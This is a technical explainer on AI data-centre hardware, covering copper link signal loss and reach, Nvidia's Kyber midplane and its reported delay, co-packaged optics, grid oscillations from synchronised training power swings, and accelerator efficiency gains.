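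Engineers state loss in decibels (dB), defined as 20 log₁₀(V_sent/V_received), so 20 dB means a tenth of the voltage arrives. A resistance R per metre in a pair with impedance Z causes a loss of 8.7R/(2Z) dB per metre. At the usual impedance of 100 ohms for such a pair, this is about 4 dB per metre. The shield also has resistance, and current crowds onto the sides of the wires that face each other. Together, these effects might raise the loss to 7 dB per metre.

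The insulation absorbs energy as well, because the field keeps reversing the polarisation of its molecules. This dielectric loss, in dB per metre, is

8.7πf√ε_r · tan δ/c

Here ε_r is the insulation's relative permittivity, c is the speed of light, and tan δ, the loss tangent, measures how much of the field's energy the material absorbs in each cycle. (This δ is an angle, not the skin depth.) Good cable insulation adds about 2 dB per metre at 56 GHz, for a total of 9 dB per metre.

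A pair of copper traces on a printed circuit board loses about 40 dB per metre, more than four times the loss in the cable, even before counting the roughness of the copper. About 22 dB of this is lost in the copper, because a trace 0.12 mm wide has far less surface than a wire. The other 18 dB is lost in the laminate, assuming a good one with a loss tangent of 0.002.

### A hundredth of the voltage

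Designers of these links commonly allow a loss of about 40 dB between the two chips at the Nyquist frequency, which leaves a hundredth of the voltage (10^(−40/20)). If the transmitted signal has a range of 1 V, the received signal has a range of 10 mV. Its four levels are then 3.3 mV apart, and a disturbance of 1.7 mV is enough to turn one level into the next.

The chip that receives this weak signal usually has transmitters beside the receiver, each sending one volt. If 0.2% of that volt couples into the incoming pair, the disturbance is 2 mV and can cause an error. The same disturbance would not matter on a short link that delivers half the voltage it sends.

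Crosstalk occurs because the electric and magnetic fields of one pair reach the next, and it generally gets stronger as frequency rises. Shielded cables keep it low. It is harder to avoid in connectors, chip packages and vias (the vertical plated holes in a circuit board), where many pairs run close together without a full shield. Designers place grounded pins between the pairs, but these take up space that could hold data pins.

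Reflections occur wherever the impedance changes. If it changes from Z₁ to Z₂, the share of the voltage that reflects is

Γ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

A step in impedance from 100 to 105 ohms reflects 2.4% of the signal. In an ordinary link, a reflection must reflect a second time to reach the receiver, which reduces it to about 0.06% of the signal. Patel and colleagues describe a harder case in Nvidia's newest links, which send 200 gigabits per second in both directions at once over the same pair. There, a single reflection close to the transmitter returns directly to the receiver beside it. If the transmitted signal is 1 V, the reflection is 24 mV, more than twice the 10 mV signal arriving from the other end. The chip can subtract the echo because the transmitted signal is known, but the subtraction must be very accurate.

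Vias cause another kind of reflection. If a signal leaves a via partway down, the unused rest of the hole is a stub. The wave reflected from the end of the stub cancels the signal at the frequency where the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long. In a typical board, a 0.75 mm stub does this at 56 GHz. Manufacturers drill away the unused part, but they have to stop within a fraction of a millimetre of the layer that carries the signal.

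### How the receiver recovers the data

Because the wiring weakens fast changes more than slow ones, each symbol smears into those that follow. The voltage the receiver measures for symbol number k is

r_k = h₀s_k + h₁s_{k−1} + h₂s_{k−2} + … + noise

where s_k is the level that the transmitter sent and each h shows how strongly a symbol affects the measurement that many symbols later. Equalisation is the attempt to remove every term except the first.

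Semiconductor Engineering's *Achieving Reliable 2m+ DAC Connectivity For AI Scale Networks* describes how a 224-gigabit receiver from Synopsys, a chip-design company, does this. An analogue filter first amplifies the high frequencies that the cable has weakened most, along with the noise at those frequencies. A digital filter then combines several neighbouring measurements so that most of the smearing cancels. Another stage multiplies the symbols it has already decoded by the known values of h and subtracts the results. This adds no noise, but a wrong decision can cause further errors. Some filter positions can move to match reflections that arrive many symbols late. Finally, the receiver compares whole sequences of symbols with the measurements and picks the most likely one.

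These methods work because smearing and reflections depend on data the receiver can determine. Crosstalk comes from unrelated data on another lane, so the receiver mostly has to treat it as noise.

Error correction removes nearly all the remaining errors. In a code that Ethernet has long used, each block has 514 data symbols and 30 check symbols, all 10 bits long, and the receiver can repair up to 15 wrong symbols per block. If one bit in 10,000 is wrong at random, a 224-gigabit lane receives a block it can't repair about once in 570 years. If one bit in 1,000 is wrong, it receives about 6,300 per second. A link can therefore seem perfect and then fail after a small loss of signal margin. Even at the lower error rate, a rack with 20,000 such lanes would receive an unrepairable block about once every ten days. Real errors also often come in bursts, which are harder to correct.

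Synopsys tested its receiver with passive cables 1, 1.5 and 2 metres long from several manufacturers. Before error correction, between one bit in 500 million and one in 2 billion was wrong, even over 2 metres, twice the length in the current standard. Synopsys says this is 100,000 times better than the specification requires. It also tested the chip with losses from 10 to 45 dB and with added crosstalk. Synopsys sells the design, and a test board doesn't have the thousands of lanes, temperature changes and worn connectors of a working cluster. Still, the results are strong evidence that 224 gigabits per second can work over a metre of copper.

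### Why faster links are shorter

At frequency f, a cable loses

a√f + bf

decibels per metre. The first term comes from the skin effect and the second from the insulation. If the link can afford a total loss B, and the packages, boards and connectors use up F of it, the longest possible cable is

L = (B − F)/(a√f + bf)

With the same modulation, doubling the data rate doubles f, which multiplies the first loss term by 1.4 and the second by 2. Doubling the rate also raises F, which reduces the loss allowance even though the cable now loses more per metre.

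The table is for the cable described above, with a total loss allowance of 40 dB. Packages, boards and connectors are assumed to lose 24 dB at 56 GHz, and 1.7 times as much each time the frequency doubles.

| Data rate per lane | Nyquist frequency | Packages, boards and connectors | Cable loss per metre | Longest cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 Gb/s | 28 GHz | 14 dB | 5.9 dB | 4.4 m |
| 224 Gb/s | 56 GHz | 24 dB | 9.0 dB | 1.8 m |
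| 448 Gb/s | 112 GHz | 41 dB | 14 dB | none |

Ethernet standards leave more margin and specify passive cables of 3 metres for lanes of roughly 50 gigabits per second, 2 metres for 100 and 1 metre for 200. Thicker wires lose less signal, but they are stiff and take up space needed for air or coolant. Manufacturers can also put amplifiers or signal-restoring chips in the ends of the cable. This extends the reach at 200 gigabits per second to about 2.5 or 3 metres, but it uses power and adds parts that can fail.

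### Why short cables lead to dense racks

Chips that share the work on each layer of a model need much faster connections to each other than to the rest of the cluster. If these connections can only be a metre or two long, all the chips and the switches between them have to fit within that distance. Halving the reach cuts the available volume to an eighth, so the same number of chips would have to be packed up to eight times as densely, concentrating their power use and heat to the same degree.

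Builders put considerable effort into shortening copper links by a few centimetres. Patel and colleagues describe a Groq tray with eight processors on each side of the circuit board to shorten the traces between them. Nvidia's Vera CPU rack has 16 compute trays above its switches and 16 below, so that copper can reach all 256 processors. At this density the rack needs liquid cooling, but Patel and colleagues estimate that copper saves more money than the cooling costs.

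Optical links would remove the distance limit, but ordinary ones use a lot of power. When Nvidia introduced its 72-GPU rack in 2024, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that using optics for the links inside it would have taken 20 kW. This figure is plausible, because each GPU sends 7.2 terabits per second, so the 72 GPUs would need 324 optical ports running at 1.6 terabits per second, and the switches would need another 324. At about 30 W each, these 648 ports would use about 19 kW, or 16% of the rack's 120 kW.

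Some builders have accepted the large cost of optical links. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 6,912 optical transceivers to link 384 accelerators across 16 racks. Google connects its TPUs with copper inside a rack and optics between racks, in a grid where each chip has direct links to only a few neighbours. Copper's short reach therefore leads to dense racks only if the builder wants very fast links between all chips without paying for optics.

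### Nvidia's Kyber rack

Nvidia's Kyber rack shows how difficult it is to put more chips within reach of copper links. Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, holds 72 GPU packages and has thousands of cables behind the trays. Kyber is supposed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages and replace most of those cables with large circuit boards called midplanes. The computing trays plug into the front of a midplane, and the switches plug into the back.

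In the version that Nvidia showed in March 2026, each rack has two midplanes and 36 computing trays with four GPUs each. Patel and colleagues count 72 switch chips in the rack and 72 wire pairs per GPU, enough for one pair to every switch. That makes 10,368 pairs, with half running through each midplane. Each GPU's pairs have to cross those of the other GPUs on their way to the switches, and they can cross only on different layers of the board. The switches are too far from the midplane for board traces, so Nvidia connects them with flyover cables, which run above the board.

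The connectors are also unusually dense. Lockwood counted about 10,000 pins on each side of a midplane in Nvidia's 2025 prototype, and more than 87,000 in the whole rack, and worried that the pins might bend when someone inserts a tray.

In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would slip by more than 12 months, to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes SemiAnalysis's explanation that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled a fallback that joined two Oberon racks back to back, because cloud companies objected to its odd design and the work of operating it. It also expected delays or small volumes for the NVL576, a separate system that joins eight Oberon racks with optics.

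Nvidia replied to James, "Our roadmap is intact", but didn't explain whether this meant the original dates or a revised plan. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) describes the reply as a denial of the delay. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Vera Rubin machines but did not address the reported delay, as *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out.

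Nvidia has not confirmed a delay since then. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said in the results of 17 November 2026 that "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, gives the roadmap as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Kyber could still be late under this roadmap, because Nvidia can also sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. As of early December 2026, the slip to 2028 is a specific claim by a well-connected research firm, and Nvidia disputes it.

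SemiAnalysis reported a manufacturing problem and did not say that the signals were too weak. Some accounts of the delay also discuss signal loss. The two problems are probably related, since a board with looser electrical requirements would be much easier to make.

James and 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, both cite trade analyses that describe a board of nearly a square metre, with 78 layers pressed together from three sections of 26 and an impedance tolerance of 5%. With 5,184 pairs and a plated hole at each end of each wire, one midplane needs more than 20,000 precise holes just for its data signals. If one hole in 100,000 were defective, about 81% of boards would have no bad holes, but at one in 10,000 only 13% would. Manufacturers can't easily repair a hole in the middle of a finished board, so even a very good process could produce mostly scrap.

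Other details in these analyses are less convincing. They give trace widths and gaps of 25 micrometres or less. Traces that narrow would lose more than 80 dB per metre at 56 GHz and use up the whole loss allowance in half a metre, so the figure may apply only to short stretches between pins. According to the analyses, a cabled version would also need more than 20,000 cables and weaken the signal severely. But cables lose less per metre than board traces, and the numbers from Patel and colleagues imply only 10,368 pairs. A stronger reason to use the midplane is that thousands of cables are heavy and slow to assemble.

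If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia can still sell as many GPUs in 2027, but no more than 72 of them can share the fastest network. 龙 reports that SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up for the delay by selling many more Oberon racks. The limit would most affect very large models that run better when more than 72 chips can exchange data at full speed.

### Shorter copper paths, denser signals or light

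The simplest alternative is to keep the cables. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to offer Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks with a cabled backplane. A big advantage of this design is that factories already know how to build it.

Co-packaged copper attaches cables directly to the chip's package, so the signal skips the circuit board. If this saved 8 of the 24 dB in the earlier example, the longest cable at 224 gigabits per second would grow from 1.8 to 2.7 metres. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia is telling its suppliers to prepare co-packaged copper for Kyber's switches. But repairs could be expensive, because a damaged cable connection might mean replacing the whole package.

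Doubling the rate again to 448 gigabits per second is harder. With four levels, the Nyquist frequency would be 112 GHz, which leaves no allowance for a cable in the example, and even co-packaged copper would reach only about 0.9 metres. Eight levels carry three bits per symbol and lower the frequency to 75 GHz, but the gap between neighbouring levels shrinks from a third of the signal range to a seventh. This narrower spacing reduces the margin by another 7 dB, and without co-packaged copper the cable in the example could be only about 0.2 metres long. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia has not managed to double the speed in one direction. Sending 200 gigabits per second both ways over one pair gives the same total without a higher frequency.

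Co-packaged optics converts electrical signals to light beside the chip. In a conventional optical link, the signal first crosses the board to a module at the edge of the tray. Nvidia said in 2025 that this path loses up to 22 dB and that co-packaging cuts the loss to about 4 dB. The lower loss reduces the signal processing needed, so a 1.6-terabit port uses 9 W instead of 30 W. At those rates, all the fast links in a 144-GPU Kyber rack would use about 23 kW instead of 78 kW.

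The table compares the options. The copper energy figure is typical for the transmitter and receiver circuits. The optical figures come from Nvidia's figures for power per port and leave out most of the energy the chips' own SerDes use.

| Option | Energy per bit | Reach | Main reliability problem | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabled backplane, 224 Gb/s | about 5 pJ | 1–2 m | thousands of cables and connectors | in use |
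| Kyber midplane | about 5 pJ | within one rack | one defect can ruin a board | 2027, or 2028 according to SemiAnalysis |
| Co-packaged copper | about 5 pJ | perhaps 2.7 m | hard to repair | planned for Kyber |
| 448 Gb/s copper | not yet clear | under 1 m | very little margin | not on Nvidia's near-term roadmap |
| Pluggable optics | 19 pJ | 100 m or more | lasers and modules fail | in use, mostly between racks |
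| Co-packaged optics | 6 pJ | 100 m or more | failures close to an expensive chip | small volumes first, then Feynman from 2028 |

Reliability may delay co-packaged optics more than energy does. Broadcom reported in 2025 that its co-packaged switches had run at Meta for a million port-hours, on 400-gigabit-per-second ports, without a brief link dropout. A Kyber-sized optical network would have about 10,000 such ports and accumulate a million port-hours in four days. Broadcom's result therefore can't rule out a dropout every day or two in such a network, and one dropout can stall every chip waiting for data.

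Nvidia plans to introduce optics between racks first. It has announced a Feynman system that joins eight Kyber racks, with 1,152 GPUs in total. Huang told analysts that this system would be all co-packaged optics, while Nvidia's technical blog mentions optics only for the connections between racks. Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside each rack because it is cheaper, easier to manufacture and more reliable. In that case Feynman's racks would stay dense, though optics would let them stand farther apart.

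## Power swings when thousands of chips work in step

Fast links let tens of thousands of accelerators work through each training step together, so their power use also rises and falls together. The cluster acts on the grid as one very large load that partly switches off and on again, often about once a second. A large grid can easily absorb one such swing, but repeated swings are more dangerous because they can match a frequency at which power lines or turbine shafts naturally oscillate.

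### One training step as a power trace

While a GPU computes, it draws close to its TDP, the sustained power that its cooling and power supply can handle. Averaging the parameter changes at the end of a step takes much less power than multiplying matrices, so a GPU with nothing left to compute drops to near its idle power. When the averaging ends, all the GPUs start computing again at almost the same time.

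Suppose each GPU draws 1,000 W while computing and 300 W while waiting. When 100,000 GPUs in a cluster start waiting at once, their power demand drops by 70 MW, about the average demand of 57,000 American homes.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), who had access to production data through their work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, published a trace of this kind from a large training job on H100 racks. GPU power can drop more than once a second or only once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Longer dips occur when the cluster saves a copy of the model. When work resumes, GPUs can exceed their TDP for about 50 milliseconds. Overlapping communication with computation shortens the dips but rarely removes them.

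A trace with sharp edges contains more than one frequency. A square wave that repeats once a second is the sum of a smooth wave at 1 Hz and weaker ones at 3, 5, 7 Hz and so on, with amplitudes a third, a fifth and a seventh of the first. For a 70 MW swing that spends equal time high and low, the 1 Hz wave has an amplitude of 45 MW (70 × 2/π) and the 7 Hz wave about 6 MW. In the H100 trace, most of the energy lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

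### Why the frequency matters more than the size

When demand suddenly falls, generators briefly produce too much power, and the excess speeds up their rotors. The grid's frequency, 60 Hz in North America, then rises at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the excess power and E the kinetic energy stored in all the rotors. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, aims to keep E above about 100 gigawatt-seconds. At that level, losing 70 MW raises the frequency by 0.02 Hz per second, so a dip lasting half a second changes it by only 0.01 Hz.

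If the dips repeat at a natural frequency of the system, each one adds to the oscillation left over from the last. The oscillation grows until damping removes as much energy per cycle as the load adds. Its amplitude is then 1/(2ζ) times the response to a very slow change of the same size, where ζ is the damping ratio. A damping ratio of 5% gives tenfold amplification, and 2% gives 25-fold.

Choukse and colleagues list three ranges in which parts of the power system can resonate.

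| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Whole regions of the grid against each other, across long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same power station or in stations close together |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine's shaft, twisting against each other |

A large steam turbine has several sections on one shaft, and the part of the shaft next to the generator carries their combined torque. Repeated twisting at one of the shaft's natural frequencies can fatigue the metal and eventually break it. Engineers call a resonance below the grid's 60 Hz sub-synchronous. A training job whose power draw repeats once a second is well below the shaft's natural frequencies, but the sharp edges in its power trace add weaker, higher-frequency components that reach them.

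In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused generators as far away as New England to oscillate. The plant's output swung by about 200 MW at roughly 0.25 Hz, close to a natural frequency of the whole eastern grid, and the oscillation stopped only when operators took the plant offline. It did no serious damage, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronised part of a large training load could be much bigger than 200 MW. At 700 W per GPU, it would take about 290,000 GPUs to match the Florida plant's swing.

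Their discussion of damping is confusing because it describes ratios above one as normal. A system with a true damping ratio above one doesn't oscillate, so these figures are presumably percentages.

Utilities can limit how many megawatts per second a load may add or drop, and how far it may fluctuate without counting as a ramp. They can also limit its fluctuation at particular frequencies. The paper's example caps the share of energy between 0.1 and 20 Hz at 20%, which the H100 trace would exceed because most of its energy is in that range.

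### Filler work, power floors and storage

The quickest remedy is to run extra work on idle GPUs. Microsoft's Firefly software checks each GPU's activity every millisecond, starts extra matrix multiplications when activity drops, and discards the results. Firefly can hold power as high as 100% of thermal design power (TDP), and it slowed the training job by less than 5%.

The hard part was measuring quickly enough. The GPU's most reliable power readings arrive every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to cancel a 20 Hz swing that repeats every 50 milliseconds. The filler also has to stop regularly to check whether real work has resumed, because the counters don't distinguish filler work from real work. Monitoring uses many processor cores, and a crash in the filler can also crash the training job on the same GPU. A cloud company can't easily add Firefly to a customer's job without the customer's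 help.

Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200's hardware. The operator sets how quickly power may rise and fall, a minimum power level (the floor), and how long the GPU should stay at the floor after its work stops. The GPU's power controller burns extra energy whenever the workload's power draw would fall below the floor. Choukse and colleagues tested this on real GPUs with an artificial load and a floor of 65% of TDP. They also simulated a 90% floor using the H100 trace from a real job, and total energy use rose by 10.5%.

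That figure is plausible. The GPU in the example, which alternates between 1,000 and 300 W, would use 10.5% more energy with a 900 W floor if it spent about 16% of its time waiting.

The floor cannot go above 90% of TDP, and the limit on short peaks cannot go below 110%, so each GPU can still vary by 20% of its TDP. If a utility allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the GPU feature alone can't keep it within that limit. The feature also wears out, so the GB200 has a counter that tracks how much of the feature's life has been used.

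Storage in the rack charges while the GPUs wait and discharges while they compute. This wastes very little energy and lowers the peak. In the example, the average power is about 890 W per GPU, so a site with perfect storage could run about 12% more GPUs on the same supply. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage because the power supplies there already convert to direct current. Storage further up the chain would leave more equipment exposed to the swings, and the failure of one large unit would be a bigger loss. They have tested rack storage only in simulation.

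| Method | Extra energy | Effect on training | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation (Firefly) | similar to a power floor | under 5% slower | real GPUs | needs constant monitoring and can crash the job |
| Power floor in the GPU | 10.5% with a 90% floor | no figure published | real GPUs at 65%, simulation at 90% | leaves a 20% variation |
| Storage in the rack | little | none expected | simulation | cost, space and limited capacity |

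The storage needed depends on how long each step lasts. For the GPU in the example, it must absorb the difference between 890 and 300 W for 16% of each step, or about 94 joules if a step takes one second. Nvidia's GB300 racks, introduced in 2025, have capacitors in their power supplies that hold about 65 joules per GPU. By this estimate, they can fully smooth steps of up to 0.7 seconds. Nvidia has said that Vera Rubin racks store about six times as much, which would cover steps of up to four seconds (0.24 Hz), nearly the whole range in the H100 trace. Newer GPUs use more power, however, so the longest steps these racks can fully smooth are shorter than estimated here.

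Smoothing the power change when a job starts or stops takes far more energy. If a 100 MW cluster has to ramp down by 1 MW per second, something must absorb an average of 50 MW for 100 seconds. With 100,000 GPUs, that is 50,000 joules each, more than 500 times the energy needed to smooth a one-second step. Installing that much storage for such rare events makes little sense, so Choukse and colleagues would use storage for the regular swings and GPU power controls for the ramps. They also propose a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies and, if the other methods fail, slows the job or disconnects part of it.

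### What the swings could do to a whole grid

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated how training jobs with unsmoothed power use affect two simplified American grids. The larger represents the western grid, with 179 connection points and a load of 60.8 GW. They added seven 1 GW data centres. Each had a load that was 80% steady and 20% fluctuating AI work, with most of the fluctuation between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The simulated training jobs used 30% less power on average while the chips synchronised, a smaller drop than in the worked example above.

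Even so, the frequency at some generators swung by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to peak. Halving the generators' inertia raised the swing to more than 0.4 Hz. American grids normally stay within a few hundredths of a hertz of 60 Hz.

The size of the grid's oscillations depended more on the frequency of the power swings than on the grid's inertia. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources gave the lowest inertia of any case, but the oscillations were smaller than in the original grid. The replacement had removed a natural oscillation at 1.06 Hz, close to the frequency of the training jobs' power swings. Keeping all the jobs' swings within a narrow band around 1 Hz made the oscillations larger.

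Spreading the data centres over a wider area also made the oscillations worse, which surprised Ko and Zhu. Some of the new sites were close to parts of the grid with other natural frequencies, and excited those as well. But in one run with the sites clustered together, the voltage at one point fell to 84% of normal and the simulation failed. Dividing the same 7 GW among three larger sites instead of seven also increased the oscillations.

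Ko and Zhu tested remedies on the second grid, which represents part of the north-east. Reducing the fluctuations at their source by 50 to 90% worked much better than increasing the generators' damping by 20 to 80%. This supports smoothing the load inside the data centre. However, the added damping was spread over distant generators and might have worked better near the load.

The sizes of these oscillations are not forecasts, because both test grids had unstable natural oscillations before Ko and Zhu added any data centres. A real operator would have to correct that instability regardless of what was connected. Ko and Zhu also had no field measurements to check their results against, though researchers at Amazon and Meta told them that the modelled loads looked realistic. Their main conclusion, that a load is most dangerous when its power swings match a weakly damped frequency of the grid,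 follows from basic physics and doesn't depend on the details of the model.

There is less evidence from real grids. Choukse and colleagues state that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronised computing loads, but they cite the same source they use for the Florida power plant. Ko and Zhu refer to monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) mentions oscillations at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas and a data centre in Virginia, but attributes them to interactions between control systems rather than to the rhythm of a training job. No public report describes a training job damaging a turbine.

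### When data centres leave the grid together

Training steps did not cause the largest recorded disturbances from data centres. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure caused a short circuit on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. Protective equipment correctly disconnected the line, but nearby data centres switched to backup power, which removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. The grid's voltage then rose, causing data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to switch as well.

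PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Operators reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, and customers saw no serious effects. Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW.

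The cause is probably that data centres are too sensitive to voltage changes, according to PJM's presentation on the incident, *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). A short circuit lowers the voltage nearby for perhaps a tenth of a second, until breakers isolate it. The battery-backed UPS units in a data centre then take over. NERC found that in the 2024 event some units counted the dips and, after three within a minute, stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. Each data centre was protecting its own computers, but their combined reaction disturbed the grid much more than the fault itself did.

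The same loss would be more serious in a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas. PJM is part of the eastern grid, whose rotors hold many times as much energy. If Texas lost 3,800 MW of demand when its rotors held 100 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency would rise by 1.1 Hz per second. It would reach ERCOT's upper limit of 60.4 Hz in about a third of a second unless batteries and generators responded first. Above that limit, generators may start to disconnect as well.

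Harmonic distortion is a separate problem with a confusingly similar name. The power supplies in a data centre can draw current in a shape that isn't a smooth 60 Hz wave. The current then contains harmonics, which are components at multiples of 60 Hz, and these distort the voltage for everyone nearby. For a mostly inductive grid connection, the distortion from harmonic number n is roughly

V_n/V₁ ≈ n(I_n/I₁)/S

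where I_n/I₁ is the harmonic's share of the current, and S is the power the grid could deliver into a short circuit at that point, divided by the site's load. If the fifth harmonic is 5% of the current and S is 10, the voltage distortion is 2.5%. That is already the total that IEEE 519, a widely used American standard, recommends for connections between 69,000 and 161,000 volts.

In 2024 Bloomberg analysed data from sensors in American homes and found that more than three quarters of the most distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data-centre activity. A lot of people and industry are also within 50 miles of a data centre, so this is weak evidence that data centres caused the distortion. A witness in Missouri proposed using measured distortion to charge large customers for the harm they cause, and staff at the state's Public Service Commission shared the underlying concern.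 Filters can remove harmonics, and power supplies that shape their input current produce fewer of them.

### New rules for large loads

Until recently, grid operators had few rules for how a large customer's equipment should behave, because motors and ordinary factories rarely caused such problems. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC asked grid companies to collect better data from data centres, install fault recorders and test new sites before they open. The companies had to report their progress, but they face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

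One of the items is the fastest expected change in a site's demand, in megawatts per minute. This helps in planning how to balance supply and demand, but it can miss a training job's power swings. A load that falls by 70 MW and recovers within a second may show no change from one minute to the next.

In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, decided that voluntary timelines were not enough. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year and a plan for further standards by March 2027. The order came six days before the 3,800 MW event in Virginia.

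NERC's first three standards cover studies and modelling, communication with grid operators, and protection and monitoring (NERC, *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads*, 2026). They passed their final ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). An earlier draft set the threshold at 20 MW and 60,000 volts. At 120 kW per rack, 50 MW would power about 400 racks, so any large training cluster would still be covered if it connects at a high enough voltage.

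NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Texas RE's *NERC Computational Load Standards* estimates that FERC is likely to approve NERC's standards in early 2027. But PJM points out that this first set contains no minimum requirements for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC plans to add those in 2027, so the new federal rules will not yet prevent another event like the one in Virginia.

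Texas has moved faster. ERCOT has adopted a rule, NOGRR282, that sets the voltage and frequency ranges in which large computing loads must stay connected and controls how quickly they return to full power. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes a recommendation to use the rule as the baseline for the whole continent. According to Cooper's *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026), the first sites built to the standard are about to open. Cooper takes this as proof that firm rules don't hold back development, but also runs ON.energy, which sells equipment for meeting them.

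NERC recommends that grid companies limit the size and frequency of a training site's power fluctuations, which ride-through rules don't do. It also recommends that data centre operators meet those limits with software, GPU power smoothing and energy storage in the racks. When damping on the grid is low, grid operators could also ask a site to postpone work that causes oscillations. These are guidelines, so for now the binding limits are those in a utility's contract with the site.

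### Does the problem cap the size of a cluster?

With today's remedies, power swings add cost but don't limit cluster size. The 100,000 GPUs in the first example, at $30,000 each, cost $600 million a year over five years. Increasing their energy use by 10.5% would cost about $6 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour, while slowing the job by 5% would waste $30 million worth of GPU time a year. Firefly and a power floor use similar amounts of extra energy, so whichever slows training less is cheaper. Neither raises the peak power the site needs. Rack storage costs more to install, but saves energy and is becoming standard in Nvidia's racks.

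The problem becomes harder as clusters grow, because the swing is proportional to the number of GPUs while the amount a local grid can tolerate stays the same. A limit of 10 MW allows a 100 MW job to vary by 10%, but a 1 GW job by only 1%. The GPU's power floor is far too coarse to keep a job within 1%, so very large sites need more storage, probably including batteries for the whole site. Each new rack can include its own storage, so the cost per GPU need not rise much. A builder who wants to connect a gigawatt site to a weak part of the grid may still have to wait for the utility's studies or choose another location.

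The swings are harder to manage at a site that runs on its own generators. Suppose the 100,000 GPUs run on gas turbines whose rotors store 0.5 gigawatt-seconds, a typical amount for about 100 MW of turbines. A 70 MW drop would raise the frequency by 4.2 Hz per second, or nearly 0.7 Hz in the 0.16 seconds that the GPUs wait. The turbines are also directly exposed to any swing that matches the natural frequency of their shafts. From the day it opens, such a site needs batteries or another fast way to steady the load.

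According to CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of grid engineers, inference (using a finished model to answer requests) causes smaller swings. Different groups of GPUs answer different users, so their peaks and dips mostly cancel out. If the 100,000 GPUs had the same individual power traces but worked in independent groups of eight, their total power would typically vary by about 0.23 MW around the average, compared with the 70 MW swing when they work in step. Inference sites still need to ride through faults, because a UPS reacts to a voltage dip the same way whatever the GPUs are computing.

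## Where past gains in accelerator performance came from

Power supply and cooling limit how many accelerators a site can run, but today's accelerators do far more computation per watt than those of a decade ago. Smaller transistors explain only part of that improvement. Much of the rest came from number formats with fewer bits and circuits built for matrix multiplication, and some of these gains can't be repeated.

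### A 5,000-fold gain in twelve years

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second. The B200, from 2024, can perform 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times as many. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split this gain into five factors in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). The annual rates in the table are calculated from those factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Growth per year | What changed |
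|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32× | 33% | 32-bit numbers gave way to 4-bit ones |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 23% | one instruction starts many multiplications |
| Manufacturing process | 3× | 10% | from 28 nm to a 4 nm-class node |
| Sparsity | 2× | 6% | the chip skips half of the multiplications |
| Die area | 2× | 6% | two large dies instead of one |
| All five multiplied | 4,800× | 103% | |

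By this breakdown, chip speed doubled every year, while the manufacturing process alone would have improved it by only about 10% a year.

Numbers with fewer bits take less energy to store, move and multiply. In an old 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 pJ, two 16-bit ones 1.1 pJ, and two 8-bit integers 0.2 pJ (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*).

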